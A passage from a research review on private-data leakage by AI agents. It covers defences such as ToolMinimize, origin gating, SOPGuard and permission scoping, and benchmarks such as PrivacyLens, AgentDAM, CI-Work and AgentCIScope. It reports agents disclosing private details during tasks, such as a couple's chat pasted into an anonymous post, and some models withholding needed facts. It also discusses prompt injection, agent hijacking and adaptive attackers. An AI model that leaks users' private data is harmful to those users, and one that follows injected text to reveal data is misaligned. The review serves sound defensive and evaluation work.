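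Dong and colleagues propose a check that uses more information. An ordinary program records the source of each protected value and compares it with the purpose of the task, the recipient and the field where the value would go. It could let an occupation go to a support service but not to a marketing service. In replays of 12 recorded sessions in two arrangements, the program blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. These results show that the program applies its rules, but they don't show that it would catch a new attack. It recognises only exact values and conversions that developers registered in advance, so a paraphrase could pass.

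### Rewriting tool calls

Blocking a call can protect the data but leave the task unfinished. Li and Xu's program, ToolMinimize, trims optional fields and makes required ones vaguer to try to keep the call usable. Some of the unneeded data in their tests was very private. When a user asked for help emailing a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks.

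The program first searches a call for ten kinds of sensitive data, using patterns and lists of revealing places, such as cancer hospitals. It then gives the call a privacy cost:

```
cost = Σ  sensitivity × exposure × unneeded
```

Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 4. Exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. The last factor is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. The weather request that named a cancer hospital goes to an outside company with no data agreement. The hospital's name scores 4, its street address 3 and its postcode 3, for a total of 10. The rewritten request scores 0.

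Next, the program decides what to do with each field. It can delete the value, make it vaguer, shorten it, or replace it with a harmless substitute, such as an invented email address. If the rewriting fails, the program blocks the call by default. The whole process usually takes under two milliseconds.

The score depends on what the tool's specification marks as necessary. An email tool needs a message body, so the basic version treats everything in the body as necessary and keeps the mention of panic attacks. Li and Xu therefore added an optional step in which GPT-4o judges each sensitive item separately. Across their 90 scenarios, this raised the average cost reduction from 71.1% to 90.9%. The step adds about 0.8 seconds per call and gives GPT-4o's provider the details the program is meant to protect.

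A valid call can still fail to do what the user needs. When the researchers ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests that needed an address the program had removed. On 50 scenarios modelled on another benchmark, only 60% of the rewritten calls kept everything the task needed.

The program also misses many direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers. Its basic patterns found 43.5% of them, and adding a name-recognition tool raised this to 73.9%. The reported reductions do not count the items it misses. The program also rewrote 10% of harmless test cases.

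ToolMinimize would need changes to stop the leak in the headphones example. A browser agent fills in a form by calling a general tool that types text into an element. The tool's specification requires some text but does not show whether the website's field is optional. ToolMinimize would also have to inspect the form, which would raise the same problem of sites marking too many fields as required.

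### Putting the sources out of reach

*GapLeak* concludes that data minimisation and least privilege are not sufficient. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. In the tests, however, the summary and the instructions changed, but the agent always had access to the sensitive sources (H). The tests therefore did not apply least privilege as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it, which is restricting what an agent can do and isolating it, with explicit authorisation for any further access.

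The findings therefore count against separation by instruction, but not against a boundary that removes H from reach, which AirGapAgent's guarantee already assumes.

With a real boundary, the agent would still lack the order number, so it would have to ask the user, or a trusted program on the device could fetch that one value. The website could still request too much, but each extra item would need a separate release instead of already being in the agent's context.

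Chrome has a partial restriction of this kind. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a gating function decides which web origins are relevant to the task. An origin is roughly a website's address, without the particular page. The agent may only read pages from one set of origins, but may also click and type on pages from another. The browser can withhold content from all other origins before it reaches the model. The gating function does not receive untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot directly influence its decisions.

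At launch, Google implemented a simpler version that tracked only the set where the agent could both read and act. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites. According to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), testers have used the agent to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms, tasks where information gaps arise.

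If the gating function classified email as irrelevant, limiting the agent by origin would keep it from searching the user's email for the order number. It would not separate pages within the shop's own site. The return form, order history and address book may all share an origin, and logging in to make the return gives the agent access to all three.

Labels based on origin have the same limitation. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. SOPGuard eliminated violations in the paper's benchmark and added 2–6% to running time. It could catch an agent copying a clinic's records into an insurer's form, but not one copying a shop's address book into the same shop's return form, because the origin does not change.

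Finer limits require someone to specify which records a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier outside the agent that sets all permissions from the task description before work begins, so a misled agent cannot widen them. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) let a language model draft short-lived permissions that can narrow the user's authority but never extend it. An ordinary program checks these permissions before any action takes effect.

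Either method can still grant too much if the request is vague. "Return my headphones" could justify access to one order or to the whole order history. Errors in such policies may also be hard to notice. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) gives the example of a system that withholds email subject lines until someone reclassifies that one field. Every later request then sends the full subject line, and no refusal or error alerts anyone.

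Google is working on further limits. Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reports a proposal from November 2026 for restricted sessions in which agents request permission before they navigate, click or run scripts. In the headphones example, the agent would have to ask the user before opening the order history. If the user were asked only to approve the finished form, the agent would already have collected the data.

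## What leakage benchmarks measure and miss

The developers of most of these designs wrote their own tests, with their own tasks and definitions of a leak, so their leak rates are hard to compare. General benchmarks give many agents the same tasks. The benchmark's designers plant private facts in a fictional user's mail, calendar or documents, then give the agent a task that requires only some of them. Booking a dental appointment might require the user's insurance number and a free afternoon, but not the fact that the user has a job interview or a meeting with a divorce lawyer. A program or another model then checks what the agent sends while carrying out the task.

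### Two ways to count leaks

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each with four facts the recipient needs and four private facts the agent should withhold. Agent A reveals one private fact in each of five tasks. Agent B reveals all four private facts in two tasks and none in the others.

```
task leak rate = tasks with at least one leak / all tasks
fact leak rate = private facts leaked / all private facts
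```

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task leak rate | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Fact leak rate | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Needed facts shared | 38 of 40 (95%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Agent A looks worse on the task leak rate, and Agent B looks worse on the fact leak rate. Neither rate measures how much needed information Agent B left out, so an agent that sent nothing would get a perfect score of zero on both.

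The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of facts in GPT-5's tasks from one of each kind to 12, more tasks had a leak because each had more facts to leak, but the share of private facts that leaked fell.

### PrivacyLens and AgentDAM

Some early tests only asked models whether a disclosure would be acceptable. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared such answers with what the same models did. It collected 493 inappropriate flows from US regulations, research papers and crowdworkers, and described each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. GPT-4 expanded each flow into a short story and then into a record of an agent's tool calls, which stops just before the agent sends anything. The model under test writes only the final message. In one case, John wants help emailing his manager, and his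 calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter.

When prompted to protect privacy, GPT-4 correctly judged 99.0% of the disclosures unacceptable, yet 24.5% of its own messages leaked private data. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, had the lowest leak rate, 19.3%, but many of its messages did not do what the user had asked. Of its helpful messages, 34.9% leaked.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole tasks in working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site for sharing code. Each of the 246 tasks comes with a chat, email or set of notes that includes irrelevant private facts. GPT-4o checks every action for leaks. Without a defence, the agents leaked in about 10–46% of tasks, mostly when they had to write long texts. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding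 a product to a wish list. One agent pasted a couple's private chat, including their names and an employer, into a supposedly anonymous request for advice.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models' answers to questions about privacy overstate how well they protect it. However, the privacy scores used for this comparison are identical to the agents' task completion scores in the main results, so they probably come from the wrong column. According to the privacy scores in the main results, GPT-4o protected the data in 63.8% of tasks, although its answers suggested it would do so in 91.5%. The two Llama models protected the data more often than their answers suggested.

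### CI-Work: sharing more and leaking more

CI-Work has 125 simulated office tasks, such as summarising code problems for a colleague. Each normally involves four needed and four sensitive pieces of information. Fu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. These are the results for five of them, in percentages:

| Model | Task leak rate | Fact leak rate | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
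| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.1 | 14.6 | 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 50.9 | 26.7 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rates of the nine models, but it also left out almost half of the needed facts. Across models and types of recipient, agents that shared more needed facts tended to leak more, though the correlation was only moderate (0.40 for the fact leak rate and 0.39 for the task leak rate). GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, for example, shared nearly the same proportion of needed facts, but Grok-3 leaked in about twice as many tasks.

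Prompting GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its task leak rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the proportion of needed facts it shared from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each piece of information gave a slightly better trade-off, as it leaked in 22.1% of tasks and shared 84.9% of needed facts.

### AgentCIScope: current agents

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The tasks contain 2,771 protected facts. Each of 12 agents, which combine eight models with four agent frameworks, ran every task five times. These are the results for seven agents, in percentages:

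| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Task leak rate, first run | Leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9 | 45.0 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8 | 49.4 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 |
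| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0 | 94.4 | 98.2 |

All the agents completed nearly all the tasks, but they leaked private data in anywhere from about a third of the tasks to almost all of them. The framework also affected the leak rate, which was 11 percentage points higher for Claude Opus 5 with OpenClaw than with Claude Code.

These figures do not estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues reworded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for exact quotations or a self-contained briefing. They then kept only the tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. This selection raises the rates and may affect the ranking. In AgentDAM, models from the same family tended to fail on the same tasks, so choosing tasks on which one OpenAI model leaked may put another, GPT-6 Astra, at a disadvantage.

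The agents protected explicit identifiers better than facts whose sensitivity depends on context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A minimiser that only looks for numbers in fixed formats would therefore mostly protect the data that agents already leak least.

### Paraphrases, inferences and mistaken judges

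The simplest way to detect a leak is to search the agent's output for the exact private text. This misses paraphrases, such as "treatment for low mood" in place of "depression", and can also raise false alarms. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examined 729 synthetic examples that Lan and others had used to train models with exact matching. About one in ten forbidden strings had four characters or fewer, so they could match unrelated text. In 28 examples, the same value was both allowed and forbidden.

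Most of these benchmarks use a model as the judge because it can recognise paraphrases, but it makes mistakes too. CI-Work's judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 88% of checks. In 38 of its 43 errors, it missed a leak that people had noticed, so the published leak rates are probably too low. AgentCIScope's judge agreed with human labels on 46 of 50 tasks, all run by a single agent.

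Changing the judge can make results from different years hard to compare. In 2024, PrivacyLens used Mistral-7B, a small model, as the judge and found leaks in about a quarter of GPT-4's messages. Tamber and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 as the judge and found leaks in 39.8% of GPT-5.5's messages and 51.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The newer models may not be worse, because a stronger judge may find more leaks.

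Inference is harder to score. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) points out that an agent can leave out a private fact and still give the recipient enough context to work it out. For instance, if the agent sends the user's manager a fertility clinic's address as the location of an appointment, the manager can guess the reason for it. What the manager can infer also depends on what they already know, which a judge may not have been told. Re-identification tests measure one form of this risk, but these benchmarks do not include them.

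### What people consider a leak

Labels can be questionable even when a judge applies them correctly. For PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of agent messages and marked which ones leaked. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in what people consider private, in which case no single set of labels can match everyone's views.

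Four recent models that judged leaks without human guidance agreed with one another only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.71 when the models also received people's annotations of other responses to the same task. Models can agree and still be wrong, but their agreement with labels written by the researchers also improved in a smaller check.

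With judges guided in this way, GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3% of PrivacyAlign's 200 test scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1%. A privacy prompt reduced these rates to 14.5% and 22.8%, although Claude then left out needed information more often. PrivacyAlign kept only scenarios that had caused leaks, so these rates don't measure how often models leak in everyday use either.

Some benchmarks penalise agents for following the user's instructions:

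- In a PrivacyLens case that Tamber and colleagues criticise, a user asks the agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The labels treat her available dates and her questions for the doctor as sensitive.
- CI-Work tests whether pressure from users increases leaks. In one example, a manager explicitly tells the agent to mention that an employee's promotion may be delayed, which the benchmark treats as sensitive.
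- In an AgentCIScope task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email to a hiring manager that quotes any details affecting a candidate's standing. GPT-6 Astra includes a note about an old misdemeanour that is still under review, and the benchmark counts this as a leak.

The hiring manager probably should not receive the note, but the instruction arguably covers it. The best response might be to ask the coordinator, but a simple leak rate does not reward asking.

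To exclude doubtful labels, AgentCIScope has a model play three people with different attitudes to privacy and counts a fact as protected only if all three object to sharing it. A human annotator agreed with 94.3% of the 157 protected labels checked. One disagreement was about personal preferences that could help hotel staff improve a guest's stay. Agents leaked preferences more than any other kind of fact, so some of the gap between identifiers and contextual facts may come from the labels.

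### Leaks outside the final message

PrivacyLens and CI-Work check only the agent's final action. AgentDAM checks every action, and AgentCIScope checks everything the agent sends or writes during the task. None of them counts private data that an agent only reads. If an agent sends the user's whole calendar to a cloud model but tells the dentist only about one free afternoon, it gets a perfect privacy score.

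These benchmarks would therefore miss the main benefit of PrivScope, Minim and PlanTwin, which hide data from the cloud model. They could even make such designs look worse than an ordinary agent, because they would count any lost utility but not the privacy gained. *Agents That Know Too Much* recommends also checking search queries, tool inputs, reasoning traces and messages between agents. It finds that few evaluations cover more than two or three of the criteria on its list, which also includes memory, inference and prompt injection.

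Most of these tests also start afresh with each task. PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues, has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails, notes and calendar entries arriving along the way. Six models protected the data in 68.1–89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0–52.9% of whole sequences. If leaks in different tasks were independent, about 10–51% of six-task sequences would have no leaks (0.681⁶ and 0.895⁶), so the low scores for whole sequences do not show that agents become more likely to leak over time. CIMemories instead measures how leaks from a stored memory accumulate.

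None of the main tests in these benchmarks includes an outside party who tries to extract data. ConVerse includes one, but its attacks are written in advance, so its results give little evidence of how an agent would handle an attacker who adapts.

### Separation designs on general benchmarks

CI-Work tested only prompts as defences, and AgentCIScope tested no defences. AgentDAM includes a simple form of separation that resembles AirGapAgent. GPT-4o removes unneeded information from the user's material before the agent starts. Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared this with a filter on the agent's output and with a privacy prompt that included worked examples. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o with screenshots and page text, in percentages:

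| Defence | Tasks completed | Task leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 36.2 |
| Filter before the task | 42.7 | 14.2 |
| Filter on the output | 41.5 | 14.6 |
| Privacy prompt | 41.5 | 8.5 |

Filtering before the task cut the leak rate by more than half and lowered task completion slightly less than the prompt did, though the paper calls it ineffective. The prompt prevented more leaks, but nobody in this test was trying to extract the data. The prompt left all the data in the agent's context, where an outside party might have persuaded the agent to reveal it, as in AirGapAgent's hijacking tests.

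Staab and colleagues designed both PrivacyBench and PrivacyFlow, the defence they tested on it. PrivacyFlow has the agent plan before it acts. The agent traces where each piece of data came from, considers what the recipient could infer and prepares a reduced plan. It then carries out the plan, blocks it or asks the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences completed without a detected leak by 22–55 percentage points, whereas a basic privacy prompt changed the success rate on individual tasks by at most 3.2 points. PrivacyFlow relies on a model's judgement of the social situation, so it does not provide AirGapAgent's guarantee.

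Direct comparisons between separation designs are rare. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) compares its system, GAAP, with CaMeL on task completion but not on privacy. Its privacy test uses seven prompt injections. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) compares another defence with a modified version of FIDES, so the results may not apply to the original. It also reasonably argues that a defence can stop leaks and still fail in practice if it breaks ordinary tasks or leads the agent to invent answers.

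### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would measure privacy and utility in the same runs and report how many runs succeeded at both. If an agent completes 70% of tasks and avoids leaks in 80%, it could do both in anywhere from 50% to 70% of them. The test should also include an ordinary agent with a good privacy prompt, because a complex design needs to improve on that.

The attacker should know how the defence works and be able to revise its attack after seeing the result of each attempt. For example, it should know the Language Converter's field list, or that *GapLeak*'s form check never clears a required field. The attacker should get the same number of attempts against every design, even though the best attack will differ between designs.

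The test should continue over many sessions with the same providers and recipients. Each party would keep everything it received, and an attacking model would try to combine it. AgentCIScope repeats a task from the same starting point, which measures how much an agent's behaviour varies but not what a provider could learn over a month.

Finally, the test should count leaks separately at every boundary. For the dental booking, it should record what reaches the cloud model, the map service, the practice and the booking website, including text the agent types into a form but never submits. If the design uses a cloud model as the minimiser or judge, the data that model receives should count too. Requests for the user's approval also need testing with real people.
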